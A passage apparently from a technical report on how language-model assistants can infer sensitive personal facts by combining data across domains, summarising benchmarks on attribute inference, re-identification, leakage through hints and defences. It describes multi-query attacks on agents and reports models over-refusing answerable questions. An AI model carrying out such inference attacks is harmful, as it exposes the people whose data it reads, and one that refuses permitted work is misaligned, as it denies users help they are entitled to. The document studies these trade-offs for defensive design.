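- It uses both to work out what the attacker is trying to learn, which the paper calls a theory-of-mind defence.
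- It votes several times on whether to answer, and a single vote against is enough to refuse.
- The agents pool their records of what the attacker has asked and been told. They all vote, and again one vote against is enough.

Patil and colleagues count a sensitive scenario as blocked if the attacker fails to reach the full conclusion, and a harmless one as successful if the questioner reaches the right answer. The balanced outcome is the average of the two rates:

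$$\text{balanced outcome} = \frac{\text{sensitive blocked} + \text{benign succeeded}}{2}$$

A system would score 50% by refusing everything or by answering everything correctly. Each cell in the table gives three percentages: sensitive scenarios blocked, benign scenarios that succeeded, and the balanced outcome.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini-2.5-pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 / 50.0 | 34.1 / 65.9 / 50.0 | 70.5 / 63.6 / 67.0 |
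| With the sensitive combination | 35.8 / 76.4 / 56.1 | 33.7 / 67.3 / 50.5 | 75.9 / 64.4 / 70.1 |
| With the combination and past questions | 29.8 / 64.4 / 47.1 | 39.1 / 73.9 / 56.5 | 92.1 / 64.0 / 78.0 |
| Reasoning about the asker's aims | 88.8 / 57.1 / 73.0 | 96.6 / 52.9 / 74.7 | 94.2 / 61.6 / 77.9 |
| Repeated votes by one agent | 97.1 / 57.4 / 78.7 | 92.7 / 61.0 / 76.9 | 81.1 / 65.6 / 73.3 |
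| Shared history and voting | 86.5 / 70.2 / 78.4 | 89.9 / 69.7 / 79.8 | 88.0 / 66.3 / 77.2 |

On the balanced outcome, plain reasoning did no better for Qwen and Gemini than refusing every question would have. The paper's abstract gives a blocking rate of about 39% for this defence, but the 39.1% in the results is for Gemini with the sensitive combination and the past questions.

Reasoning about the asker's aims blocked 89–97% of the sensitive scenarios. Compared with plain reasoning, it lowered success on harmless tasks by 12 to 13 percentage points on Qwen and Gemini, but by only 2 points on GPT-5. Shared history with voting blocked slightly fewer sensitive scenarios on average (86–90%), and success on harmless tasks was a little higher than with plain reasoning on all three models. The asker still failed about a third of the harmless tasks under this defence, so much of that failure is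 unrelated to privacy.

A record of past questions raised GPT-5's blocking rate from 75.9% to 92.1%, but Qwen couldn't make use of the record and did slightly worse with it. With GPT-5, supplying the record alone worked about as well overall as the more elaborate defences. Pooling records among agents may not be essential, since repeated votes by a single agent gave Qwen about the same balanced outcome as pooling did. With 119 scenarios, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

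All the defences except plain reasoning were told which combination was sensitive, so their high blocking rates show how well agents can enforce a known rule. If a company can list its sensitive combinations, ordinary software can check a user's history against the list without a model's judgement. A model would be most valuable for combinations that nobody has listed, but plain reasoning, the only defence tested without being told the combination, was the weakest.

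The second qualification is that an inference counts as blocked even if the attacker reaches part of it. In the Honolulu scenario, reasoning about the asker's aims hid the payments and personal details, but the attacker still learned which flights were involved. If an attacker learned only that Dana visits some clinic every Tuesday, she would be harmed nearly as much as if they learned which one.

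The theory-of-mind defence also creates a new record to protect, because the agent is prompted to write down the likely inference and the risky combination before it decides. In *PrivAct*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue that such defences can expose sensitive information in their reasoning even when the final answer is clean. An agent protecting Dana could write that her manager appears to be finding out about cancer treatment, and anyone who could read that note would learn the secret.

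### Colleagues, new accounts and outside knowledge

A history covers only one person's questions. If Dana's manager asks about her taxis and a colleague looks up the address, neither history contains both sources, although

$$M \subseteq H_{\text{manager}} \cup H_{\text{colleague}}$$

The company could give a whole team one shared history, but the system would then refuse questions from people who had seen nothing sensitive themselves, because a colleague had. Larger teams would reach the limits sooner. Brewer and Nash's rule has the same weakness as separate histories, since by design it allows two analysts to each hold the secrets of a different competitor and can't stop them from sharing what they know.

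Someone who opens a second account starts with an empty history. Opening one is difficult inside a company that ties each login to an employee, but easy on a public service that asks only for an email address.

The system also can't record what people learn elsewhere. Brewer and Nash count only information that is on the computer and that the user has previously accessed. Dana's manager doesn't need an assistant to notice her empty chair on Tuesdays, and can find the clinic with an ordinary web search. A company can allow for this by adding what it expects the manager to know, $K_u$, to the history:

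$$M \not\subseteq H_u \cup K_u \cup \{t\}$$

If $K_u$ includes everything on the public web, it always includes the directory. The expense claims are then enough to complete the inference, and the only protection is to remove the addresses before the manager sees them. Guarding the combination makes sense only if at least one of the sources is hard to get any other way.

### The log and the refusal

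To enforce these rules, a system has to keep a record of what it has disclosed to each person, possibly for years, because a clinic's address doesn't become less revealing after a month. This log is sensitive because it collects the clues in one place, as happens in the shared-history version of Patil and colleagues' experiment, where the agents pool the answers they have already given the attacker. A company can reduce this risk by recording that the manager has received addresses from Dana's claims but not the addresses themselves, though the log would still show who has been asking about whom.

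The system also needs a rule for when it can't read the log. If it treats an unreadable log as an empty one, it will ignore every user's earlier queries whenever the log is unavailable. Tallam describes a similar failure in a business platform, where software that couldn't link a session to its workspace silently continued with wider access. The fix was to make the request fail instead.

A refusal can also reveal what it is meant to protect. Suppose someone has learned from a database that the largest of three bonuses is $9,000, and then asks for the largest of the first two. If that is also $9,000, the answer is safe, because it doesn't reveal which of the two got it. If it is lower, the answer would reveal that the third bonus is $9,000, so the database refuses. Anyone who knows this rule can work out the third bonus from the refusal.

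The same thing can happen with Dana's records. Suppose the manager looked up the cancer clinic last year for a harmless reason. Under the narrowest version of the Brewer-Nash rule, the system would have to hide any taxi claim that shows the clinic's address. If it displays all of Dana's claims except the Tuesday ones, the manager can guess that the missing claims are connected to the clinic.

To avoid this, the system has to base each decision to refuse only on what the user already knows. The database would refuse the second question about bonuses whatever the answer was. The expenses program would hide the addresses on all claims from a manager who had ever used the directory, and the assistant would refuse to identify any address that the manager had seen on a claim. The manager then learns nothing about Dana from the refusals, but also can't find out that another employee's taxi went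 to a restaurant.

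## What a model can still infer from a single domain

Domain boundaries rest on the assumption that sensitive facts stay in the domain named for them, with illnesses in the health records and salaries in payroll. But Dana's taxi claims, which belong to the expenses domain, contain almost everything someone needs to guess that she is ill. Information that indicates something else in this way is called a proxy. If a company restricts access to its health records but leaves good proxies in other domains, anyone who relies on its domain labels will overestimate how well the data is protected.

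### Proxies in shopping and phone data

*Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (Berke, Pentland and colleagues, 2025) tested how much people's purchases reveal about them. It used the purchase histories of 4,248 American customers who had also answered a survey about themselves. A simple statistical model predicted each person's traits using only the categories of product they had bought. The paper scored the model by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random person with a trait above a random person without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

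The model scored 0.91 for identifying women, 0.73 for smoking and 0.61 for diabetes. The survey asked whether anyone in the household had diabetes, however, and the score rose to 0.82 among people who lived alone and didn't share their account. Some of the revealing purchases were obvious, such as containers for used needles, whose buyers had more than seven times the odds of diabetes. Pickles were a less obvious example, as customers who bought them were more likely to be white. Companies might think to label needle containers as health information, but few would label pickles as information about race.

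Language models can find proxies without a statistical model trained for the purpose. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) had 465 volunteers install an app that read their calendar, contacts, current location and ten photos. Two Llama models examined each kind of data separately, and a further step chose five inferences to show each volunteer. About 11% concerned medical conditions or mental health. In one case, a model inferred a medical appointment, possibly for a pregnancy, from a calendar entry with a name and the word "ultrasound".

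The volunteers rated 48.8% of the inferences as accurate and another 16.7% as somewhat accurate. Some were easy to get right because they applied to many people or referred to "you or someone close to you". But the models were small by current standards and had less than three minutes per person on average, so a company with more computing power could probably do better.

### *Beyond Memorization*

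Ordinary writing contains proxies too. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) made the first large measurement of what language models can infer about people from their text. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles, using forums where personal details were likely to come up. They read the comments and recorded what they could work out about each writer's age, sex, location, birthplace, education, occupation, relationship status and income. This produced 1,066 labels they were at least quite certain about. They then had nine language models infer the same attributes from the comments.

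GPT-4's first guess matched the label in 85.5% of cases, and one of its first three guesses did in 95.2%. Its first guesses were most accurate for sex (97.8%) and least accurate for income (62.5%), with location at 86.2%. In one example, a writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn. After a commercial tool had deleted places, names, dates and similar details from the comments, GPT-4 still got about 55% of locations right, partly from local slang.

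These figures measure agreement with careful readers, who could search the web and see which forum each comment came from. They don't show that GPT-4 could work out 85% of the facts about a random person, because the test left out everything the readers couldn't determine. The models' low cost and speed are perhaps more worrying than their accuracy. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models did the work for a hundredth of the price of human readers and 240 times faster.

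Later studies tested other kinds of data and newer models. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro inferred traits from the advertisements people saw. People and models both struggled to infer income from a short period of browsing, but Gemini did much better with a longer record. Defences have also improved. A defence in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reduced open models' inference accuracy to below 5% on text from real users, though only part of the method works with closed models.

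An agent with web search can also identify the person. Ko and colleagues gave such an agent 40 of the anonymous search histories that AOL released in 2006. In 10 cases, it named a specific person and the researchers could confirm the match from public evidence. They had chosen histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests, so the rate would be lower for ordinary histories. Identifying the person links them to every search in the history, including any about debt or illness.

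In the results above, income was hard to infer from comments and from short periods of advertising, and shopping predicted some traits only weakly. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) disputes the belief that any data reveals everything, and these results don't support it either. Separating domains still removes the strongest evidence, but how much protection that gives depends on which proxies remain.

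### When the model already knows the address

Staab and colleagues graded each label by how hard it was for a person to work out. Level 3 labels required reasoning, while level 4 labels often required a web search, for instance to find out where people drink a certain local beverage. GPT-4 had no search tool but did better at level 4 (84.2%) than at level 3 (77.9%), evidently because it had learned many of these facts in training.

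A model can use this knowledge to fill a gap that a restriction was meant to leave. Suppose the company removes the address directory from the assistant that Dana's manager uses. If the clinic's website was in the training data, the model may still recognise the address on her taxi claims. Removing the directory then changes nothing. With *M* for the sources the inference needs, *D* for the sources the model can read and *W* for what it learned in training, the restriction works only if

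$$M \not\subseteq D \cup W$$

The company controls *D*, but it has no list of what is in *W*. A large hospital's address probably appears on thousands of web pages, while a small clinic that opened last month may not appear in the training data. The model may also produce the wrong address and mislead the manager about where Dana goes.

The company could ask the model what is at each address, but a wrong answer wouldn't prove that the model doesn't know. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) tested models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, which answered factual questions substantially better when software limited their output to a set of real names. Ordinary questions therefore reveal less than a model knows, so a multiple-choice test would probably be safer.

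A more radical option is to train a model without such knowledge. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) proposes replacing the names of people, places and events in the training data with placeholders, so that the model can't associate facts with them. When someone uses the model, software makes the same replacements in the question and documents, then restores the names in the answer. This could stop the model from recognising the clinic. But it requires training a model from scratch, and the model would still have general knowledge, so it could infer that someone who buys insulin probably has diabetes. For Dana, removing the address from the claims would be much easier.

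### Working out a figure the model must withhold

A single document can also contain everything a model needs to work out a secret. *Doc-PP* (Jang, Chang and Lee, 2026) tested this with 90 long reports, mostly from businesses and researchers. Each test gave a model part of a report and an instruction not to disclose a particular item. In one example, the item was a company's revenue in the Middle East. The model found the region's percentage of revenue in a pie chart and the total revenue in the text, then multiplied the two.

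Some questions asked for the secret directly. Others asked for a summary or explanation that would be incomplete without it. The models revealed the secret more often in response to the second kind:

| Model | Asked directly | Asked for a summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.1% | 25.7% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 31.4% | 46.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 49.4% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 75.6% | 93.5% |

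These rates count both inference and direct disclosure. For just over half the questions, all the evidence was in a single passage of text, so the model often only had to repeat what it read. Only about 16% of questions required several passages or tables, or a mixture of text and images. Inference seems to make the problem worse. On the summary questions, Gemini-3-Flash revealed the secret in 72.8% of cases that relied on one passage and 84.6% of those that relied on several.

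### Hints in a discreet reply

A model's answer can let a reader infer a sensitive fact without stating it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that reply to messages on a user's behalf, for example to book a hotel. The assistant's memory included three records pointing to a sensitive fact, such as diabetes, that the task didn't require. In one example, the assistant requests a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. It never mentions diabetes, but a colleague arranging the trip could easily guess that the user has it.

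Another language model played the recipient and made up to three guesses about the sender. To allow for lucky guesses, Huang and colleagues compared the results with replies written without the sensitive records:

$$\text{leakage} = \Pr(\text{correct guess} \mid \text{records present}) - \Pr(\text{correct guess} \mid \text{records absent})$$

A case counted as a leak if any of its five replies revealed the sensitive fact. When instructed not to overshare, GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the fact in fewer than 1% of cases but still leaked it through hints in 16.2–25.2%. More reasoning didn't reduce GPT-6.1 Sol's leakage.

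Deleting the name of the condition from the records made almost no difference either. When only the recipient's first guess was counted, leakage from GPT-6.1 Sol was 21.0% with the original records and 20.6% without the names. One of these records, about tax deductions, listed insulin and a glucose monitor. A system that labels documents by source would put it under finance, and a search for the word "diabetes" would no longer find it.

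Even without such hints, an assistant's choices can reveal what it knows about a user. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that outsiders could still recover a substantial amount of this information when defences were applied to the assistant's responses.

### How people react to inferences about themselves

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their past conversations. The study's software extracted facts from their messages, drew further inferences and linked each inference to the messages behind it. Each participant chose six inferences to rate, and the software added six it had flagged as especially sensitive. One rating was missing, leaving 215.

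Participants were more curious than upset, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5. However, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Participants rated 166 of the 215 inferences as accurate, but thought 23 of those weren't useful for the system to have. Some objected to errors, such as when the software treated a single request as a habit.

Participants' comfort depended heavily on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the AI company improving its conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools acting on the user's behalf. The participants were few and unusually familiar with AI, and nobody asked them about an employer. Dana would presumably be even less comfortable with her manager learning about her illness.

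Monteiro and colleagues argue that limiting inputs can't fully control inference. People have to share some information to get help, and they struggle to predict what a model will infer from it. A model that sees only part of a message can still draw conclusions from that part.

### Checking the conclusion

Monteiro and colleagues therefore propose also checking the inferred claims. When the system draws a new conclusion about a user, it would show them the conclusion and the messages behind it, and the user could reject it before it influenced later conversations. Users could also correct a stored conclusion, restrict its use or let it expire. The system would need approval for the specific recipient and purpose before passing a conclusion to anyone else. They haven't tested these controls.

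Such a check can restrict a statement by its content, whereas labels that follow the sources can't. "Dana is probably having cancer treatment" is health information even if it comes from a taxi claim. But the manager can't review the statement, because that would reveal the secret, so the software would have to decide or ask Dana.

The obvious reply is that the check only works if something recognises the inference. Jang and colleagues tested a version in which a model first splits its answer into separate claims. It then checks each claim against the instruction and writes a new answer from those that pass. They compared this with asking the model to revise the whole answer. For Gemini-3-Flash, the results on summary questions were:

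| Check | Secrets revealed | Required harmless content included |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 69.0% |
| Revise the whole answer | 38.8% | 66.9% |
| Check each claim | 30.5% | 55.8% |

Checking each claim cut disclosure by more than half but also removed useful content. It failed in one case where the model had to withhold the size of a company's new share buyback, $10 billion. The check removed that figure but kept the claim that the previous programme had "also" authorised $10 billion, because that claim was about the old programme. A reader could still infer the size of the new buyback from the word "also".

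This test at least identified the secret item for the model. A check that protects Dana would have to detect that a harmless-looking answer points to an illness. Some evidence suggests that models can avoid one kind of inference when told what to look for. In Ko and colleagues' tests, Claude 4.5 linked an anonymous record to a known individual in 77% of tasks that didn't ask for it. A privacy instruction reduced this to 7%, while task completion fell from 97% to 92%. When the user asked the model to find a particular person, the instruction almost eliminated successful matches, but completion of the legitimate part of the task fell from 99% to 45%.

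A more general check could have a second model, like the recipient in *InferPriv*, read the whole answer and guess what it reveals. Huang and colleagues suggest having a model rewrite revealing replies before the assistant sends them, but they haven't tested it. Their recipient model often guessed the sensitive fact without a list of possibilities, so it could presumably catch many hints. The experiment can't show how many it would miss, because a hint counted as a leak only if that model guessed correctly. The check would also block some answers that reveal nothing true if it acted on guesses like those in Radway and colleagues' study, where volunteers rated 31% of the inferences about them as inaccurate.

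The checker needs the reader's background knowledge, as does a minimiser when it tests what its selection reveals. The checker may need the directory that the company withholds from the assistant to recognise the clinic from its address.

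## Which useful answers are lost when domains are separated

A boundary between domains stops a model from combining information across them, whether the purpose is harmful or useful. Suppose one clinic has prescribed warfarin, a blood thinner, to a patient who now sees a doctor at another clinic about back pain. Ibuprofen is a common treatment for back pain, but taking it with warfarin can cause serious bleeding. An assistant that reads only the second clinic's records can't warn the doctor. Separation can also hide fraud. An employee might claim reimbursement for a laptop that the purchasing department has already paid for, and only someone who compares the claims with the purchases will notice.

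Both warnings are cross-domain inferences that reveal something sensitive about a person. They are legitimate because the doctor and the auditor are entitled to the result. A rule based only on which domains a question joins applies equally to the auditor and Dana's manager, so it removes the useful answer along with the risk.

### Four kinds of loss

If the doctor asks whether the patient can take ibuprofen, the boundary can affect the answer in four ways:

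| Loss | What happens |
|---|---|
| No answer | The assistant declines because it can't see the patient's other prescriptions |
| Incomplete answer | It mentions a past stomach ulcer from this clinic's records and adds that it hasn't checked any other clinic |
| Confident wrong answer | It says that the patient takes nothing that interacts with ibuprofen |
| Delay or storage | The doctor phones the other clinic and waits, or each clinic keeps a copy of the other's prescriptions |

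A confident wrong answer is more dangerous than a missing or incomplete one because it gives a doctor no reason to ask elsewhere.

An assistant may also decline more often than the boundary requires. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model three true but irrelevant passages and an instruction to answer only from the retrieved text, and the model declined in all 147 runs. With no passages and a different instruction, it got 83.7% of answers right from what it had learned in training. Some models decline even when they have all the evidence they need. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 25.9% of cases and GPT-5 in 6.5%. To measure how many useful answers are lost to a boundary, a company therefore has to run the same model without the boundary. Otherwise it will also count answers that the model would have declined to give anyway.

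Removing a source could reduce accuracy slightly on most questions but greatly on a few, and an average can hide this. In *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models passages from research papers, with or without a graph of facts extracted from the same papers. On biology questions that link several facts, the graph raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B from 22.1% to 37.7% on difficult questions, but only from 34.7% to 35.2% on regular ones. This is indirect evidence about separating domains, because the graph and the passages came from the same papers.

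### Confident answers from partial evidence

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if the information in it supports a plausible answer to the question. This test doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a system can apply it before answering. A language model applied it correctly to 93% of 115 hand-labelled examples.

The models of that time declined less often once they had some retrieved text. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without retrieval but only 18.6% with it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. However, the leading models were still right 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient, through prior knowledge or lucky guesses, so refusing all such questions would lose those correct answers too.

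Retrieval seems to help newer models decline questions when they lack the answer. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, saved a March 2025 copy of the wiki for the game Minecraft and asked 27 models about features that the wiki documented only later. The models declined to answer in 17.1% of cases without retrieval and 56.4% after one search. Allowing up to two more searches lowered the rate to 46.4% and barely changed accuracy on answerable questions (68.5% to 69.3%). In one case, a model correctly declined after one search, but after searching further it answered a question about one creature from a passage about another. An agent that keeps searching within its own domain could make the same mistake.

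Thakur and colleagues also count it as a failure if a model denies that something exists just because it can't find it. When asked about copper horse armour, which the saved pages didn't mention, Qwen3 32B answered that this was not a recognised item and would give no protection. A medical assistant would make the same mistake if it said that a patient takes no blood thinners when it could see only that one clinic hadn't prescribed any.

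Two tests suggest that even the newest models often still fail to notice that something is missing. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on science questions and replaced the correct answer option with a wrong one. The models declined to answer only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points more often. ChatGPT Astra had the largest increase, but it had already declined 63.0% of the time when the correct option was there. In a similar test on clinical questions, *When Confidence Fails* (2026) found that even the better models chose "insufficient information" in fewer than 40% of cases. Removing an answer option is only a rough substitute for hiding a record.

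The most direct evidence about access control comes from Tallam (2026), in *Partial Evidence Bench*, a set of 72 business reviews. In one, the visible documents support buying a company with caution, but a hidden annex reveals an uninsured liability that should stop the purchase. The main measure covers tasks where important evidence is hidden:

$$\text{unsafe completeness} = \frac{\text{answers that look complete and don't correctly report the gap}}{\text{tasks with important evidence hidden}}$$

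A simple program that always answered from the visible documents scored 100% by design. On the purchase reviews, Claude Haiku scored 28.6% and GPT-4o 4.8%, while Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B scored zero. These low rates may understate the problem in ordinary retrieval, because one of the visible documents in the example mentions that restricted material has been left out, and a retrieval filter normally leaves no such note.

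Tallam recommends that systems report what is missing and which conclusions it affects. But the ideal report for the purchase example names a liability annex, so readers learn that there may be a liability problem. If the assistant told Dana's manager that the explanation for her absences was in the health records, it would disclose almost as much as the records themselves. A safer notice would list the domains the assistant had searched, in the same words whether or not anything relevant lay outside those domains. But the doctor couldn't tell from such a notice when it was worth phoning the other clinic.

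Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, trained models so that their confidence matched how often they answered correctly from the available evidence. On clinical diagnosis and questions that link several facts, this reduced the Brier score, which measures error in confidence estimates, by up to 60%. Training a model simply to decline can reduce wrong answers but also leave answerable questions unanswered. Trust-Align 3B, a small model trained this way, correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions in DeclineCraft, up from 35.7% for its base model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

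### Sensitive facts that look relevant

Separating domains loses useful answers when the facts a task needs look like those it must not reveal, as they often do in office work. Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CI-Work* with 125 invented workplace tasks, such as reporting to a superior or writing to an outside partner. An agent searches email, chats, calendars and meeting records and finds eight entries related to the task, four that the recipient needs and four that the recipient must not get. An agent preparing for a negotiation, for example, may find both the terms to offer and the price at which its own side would walk away.

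These are the results for five of the nine models:

| Model | Tasks with a sensitive entry disclosed | Sensitive entries disclosed | Needed entries passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 8.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 31.1% | 14.6% | 96.2% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |

Models that passed on more of the needed entries tended to disclose more of the sensitive ones, but the correlation was moderate (0.40). The trade-off varies between models: GPT-5 was almost as useful as Grok-3 and disclosed less than half as much. With a privacy instruction, GPT-5 disclosed sensitive entries in 21.3% of tasks, down from 27.8%, but it also passed on fewer of the needed entries (81.0%, down from 93.0%). Asking it to consider the roles of sender and recipient reduced disclosure about as much (to 22.1%) and preserved more of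 the needed entries (84.9%).

A similarity threshold would be a poor defence here, as it was for memories, because useful and sensitive entries both resemble the request. Domain labels could remove some of the sensitive entries, such as staff records when the request is about a supplier negotiation. But the walk-away price belongs to the same negotiation as the offer, so a domain boundary would have to remove both or neither.

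### Agents with separate data and a shared memory

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) measures what happens when several colleagues' data is divided among agents. Each of its 265 scenarios requires a decision, such as whether a hospital can discharge a patient. The doctor may know whether the patient is stable, the physiotherapist whether the patient can walk, and the social worker whether the patient has help at home. Two labels on each fact specify whether the decision should use it and which users may see it.

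In one arrangement, a single agent had everyone's data. In another, each user had an agent that could see only that user's data and had to ask the other agents for the rest. All the agents had a strong privacy instruction.

| Model and arrangement | Needed facts gathered | Correct decisions | Inappropriate facts shared | Messages between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one agent | 97.0% | 73.7% | 24.8% | None |
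| GPT-5.6 Sol, separate agents | 53.9% | 59.3% | 9.2% | 12.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, one agent | 98.7% | 83.3% | 40.3% | None |
| Claude Fable 5.1, separate agents | 67.5% | 71.1% | 11.4% | 7.6 |

Separation reduced inappropriate sharing, but agents made many decisions without the facts they needed. Gupta and colleagues designed every task so that the agents could solve it without revealing anything inappropriate, so agents that were better at asking for facts and judging which ones to share could avoid much of this loss. Separation also added delay, since each message requires another call to the model.

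Memory recovered part of the loss in a different way. In a test with 36 of the scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol's separate agents each got a private memory and access to a shared one. The table compares results without and with this memory:

| Privacy instruction | Needed facts gathered | Facts exposed to the wrong user | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% → 92.6% | 28.0% → 50.0% | 14.5 → 2.9 |
| Mild | 65.0% → 88.7% | 22.0% → 45.9% | 14.7 → 2.9 |
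| Strong | 50.1% → 64.3% | 14.9% → 35.6% | 13.8 → 3.1 |

Shared memory raised completeness by 14.2 to 24.9 percentage points and greatly reduced the number of messages. But the violations moved into the memory and became more common. With no privacy instruction and no shared memory, the agents' messages exposed 28.0% of restricted facts to the wrong user. With shared memory, the messages exposed none, so an audit of the messages alone would have found a large improvement, but the memory itself exposed 49.8%.

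The gain in completeness came from the shared memory. In another comparison with the strong instruction, private memories alone lowered completeness from 53.9% to 47.1% and left exposure unchanged at 13.4%. A shared memory alone raised completeness to 68.2% and exposure to 34.4%. Like CI-Work, this benchmark measures whether stated facts reach the wrong place, so neither measures how often a model infers unstated facts.

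### What a boundary costs over 1,000 questions

A calculation with invented numbers can compare lost answers with exposed inferences. Suppose an assistant gets 1,000 legitimate questions, of which 850 need one domain and 150 need two. A router picks the right domain or pair of domains 95% of the time, and its mistakes always open a single domain that isn't enough. Whenever the assistant opens two domains, its answer has a 4% chance of exposing a sensitive inference.

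Coverage is the share of questions for which the needed sources remain reachable. If *r* is the router's accuracy, *s* is the share of questions that need two domains and *a* is the share of those requests that the company approves, then

$$\text{coverage} = r(1-s) + r\,a\,s$$

Under strict separation, *a* is 0. With approved exceptions, *a* is 1, assuming the company approves every legitimate request. Without separation, the assistant searches everything and needs no router.

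| Policy | Questions covered | Coverage | Questions that open both domains | Exposed inferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict separation | About 808 | 80.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Approved exceptions | 950 | 95.0% | About 143 | About 6 |
| No separation | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 40 |

Strict separation loses about 193 answers. The boundary accounts for 150 of them, so even a perfect router would raise coverage only to 85%. Allowing exceptions recovers about 143 answers and exposes about 6 inferences, or one for every 25 answers. Removing the boundary completely gains only 50 more answers but exposes another 34 inferences, because it also opens both domains for the 850 questions that need only one.

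The result depends on the assumptions. Questions that need two domains may expose inferences more often than others. If 20% of them did, the total number of exposed inferences would be about 29 with exceptions and 64 without separation. Routers also do worse when there are many similar sources, and at 79% accuracy strict separation would cover only 67% of questions. The zero for strict separation counts only inferences that need both domains within a single question, so it excludes those drawn from proxies inside one domain and those people make by combining answers from different days.

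### Testing a restriction fairly

A restriction can look effective simply because it blocks everything. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o wrongly answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but also refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. A fair test therefore pairs each forbidden inference with a permitted one of the same structure.

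The test could pair Dana's case with that of Omar, a salesman who is out every Thursday afternoon and takes taxis to one address, which the directory lists as a client's office. A finance clerk wants to know which client to bill. The clerk's question needs the same three sources as the manager's, linked in the same way. Another pair could keep Dana's records and change only the person asking, from the manager to a benefits officer arranging her sick pay. A ban on combining the sources would block both questions in each pair, so the test would show that the ban also loses useful answers.

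The wording of the test questions should not reveal which ones are forbidden. If only the forbidden questions mention health, a filter can pass the test by looking for medical words. Thakur and colleagues reduced this problem by generating answerable and unanswerable questions in the same way and choosing the question-writing model whose two kinds of question were hardest to tell apart.

The results should include the share of forbidden inferences blocked and the share of permitted ones completed, because an average such as the balanced outcome can hide which of the two is low. It also helps to count the pairs in which the system handled both questions correctly, because a system that blocks 70% of forbidden inferences and completes 70% of permitted ones could be right on both in anywhere from 40% to 70% of pairs. The results should also divide failed permitted questions into refusals, incomplete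 answers and confident errors, and include the time each answer took.

Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) offer a useful template for such a test in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*. They asked each question with irrelevant, partial, just enough and extra evidence. A model succeeded on a question only if it began answering when the evidence became sufficient. A small model trained to do this succeeded on 80.7% of questions. A version trained only on answerable examples had the best ordinary accuracy but succeeded on none, because it answered at every level. A privacy test could instead vary the number of domains the system has opened, and test both a permitted and a forbidden reader at each level.

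The test should also cover several sessions. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that each of their scenarios tests one task in isolation, so the benchmark can't detect when a fact from one task resurfaces in another. A fuller test would ask the three questions about Dana on different days, in different programs and in different orders, with harmless questions in between. It would do the same with Omar's questions and report both rates after each session, since a system that remembers past questions might block more and more permitted work.

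### Exceptions and what they reopen

If a boundary blocks a legitimate question, the system can ask someone other than the user to approve an exception. Deciding what to show the approver is hard, because a request to "compare Dana's claims with the directory" doesn't show what the comparison will reveal, but a draft of the answer would disclose the secret. Requests about health should therefore go to someone already entitled to health information, such as the benefits officer.

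Approval also takes time. In the calculation above, the approver would get about 143 requests per 1,000 questions, which is almost five hours of work at two minutes each. Someone who approves nearly every request may also soon stop reading them carefully.

Emergencies need a faster route. Many hospitals let a doctor override a restriction by giving a reason, and review the override afterwards. This approach, often called "breaking the glass", deters misuse rather than preventing it. It works best when each user is identifiable and someone checks the log, but a review can't undo a disclosure. A person should have to start the override, because an agent might accept a false claim of an emergency in a document it reads.

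An exception can also reopen the boundary for longer than intended. Suppose an emergency doctor uses one to combine two clinics' records, and the assistant saves a summary in the ordinary patient file. The next day, a receptionist's question about an appointment could retrieve that summary, even though the doctor's access has expired. To prevent this, the assistant should handle the exception in a separate conversation and save nothing to shared memory. Any document it produces should carry the labels of both sources and of the conclusion. The system should also add the answer to the doctor's history so that later checks account for the doctor having seen it.

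A narrower exception could work like the yes-or-no address check, with a program that checks the patient's prescriptions for interactions with ibuprofen and returns only a warning. The warning would still reveal that the patient takes one of a limited number of medicines, but it would hide the diagnosis and everything else in the file. If doctors ask for the same exception every day, the clinics could make this check routine and allow access to the full records only for cases it can't resolve.
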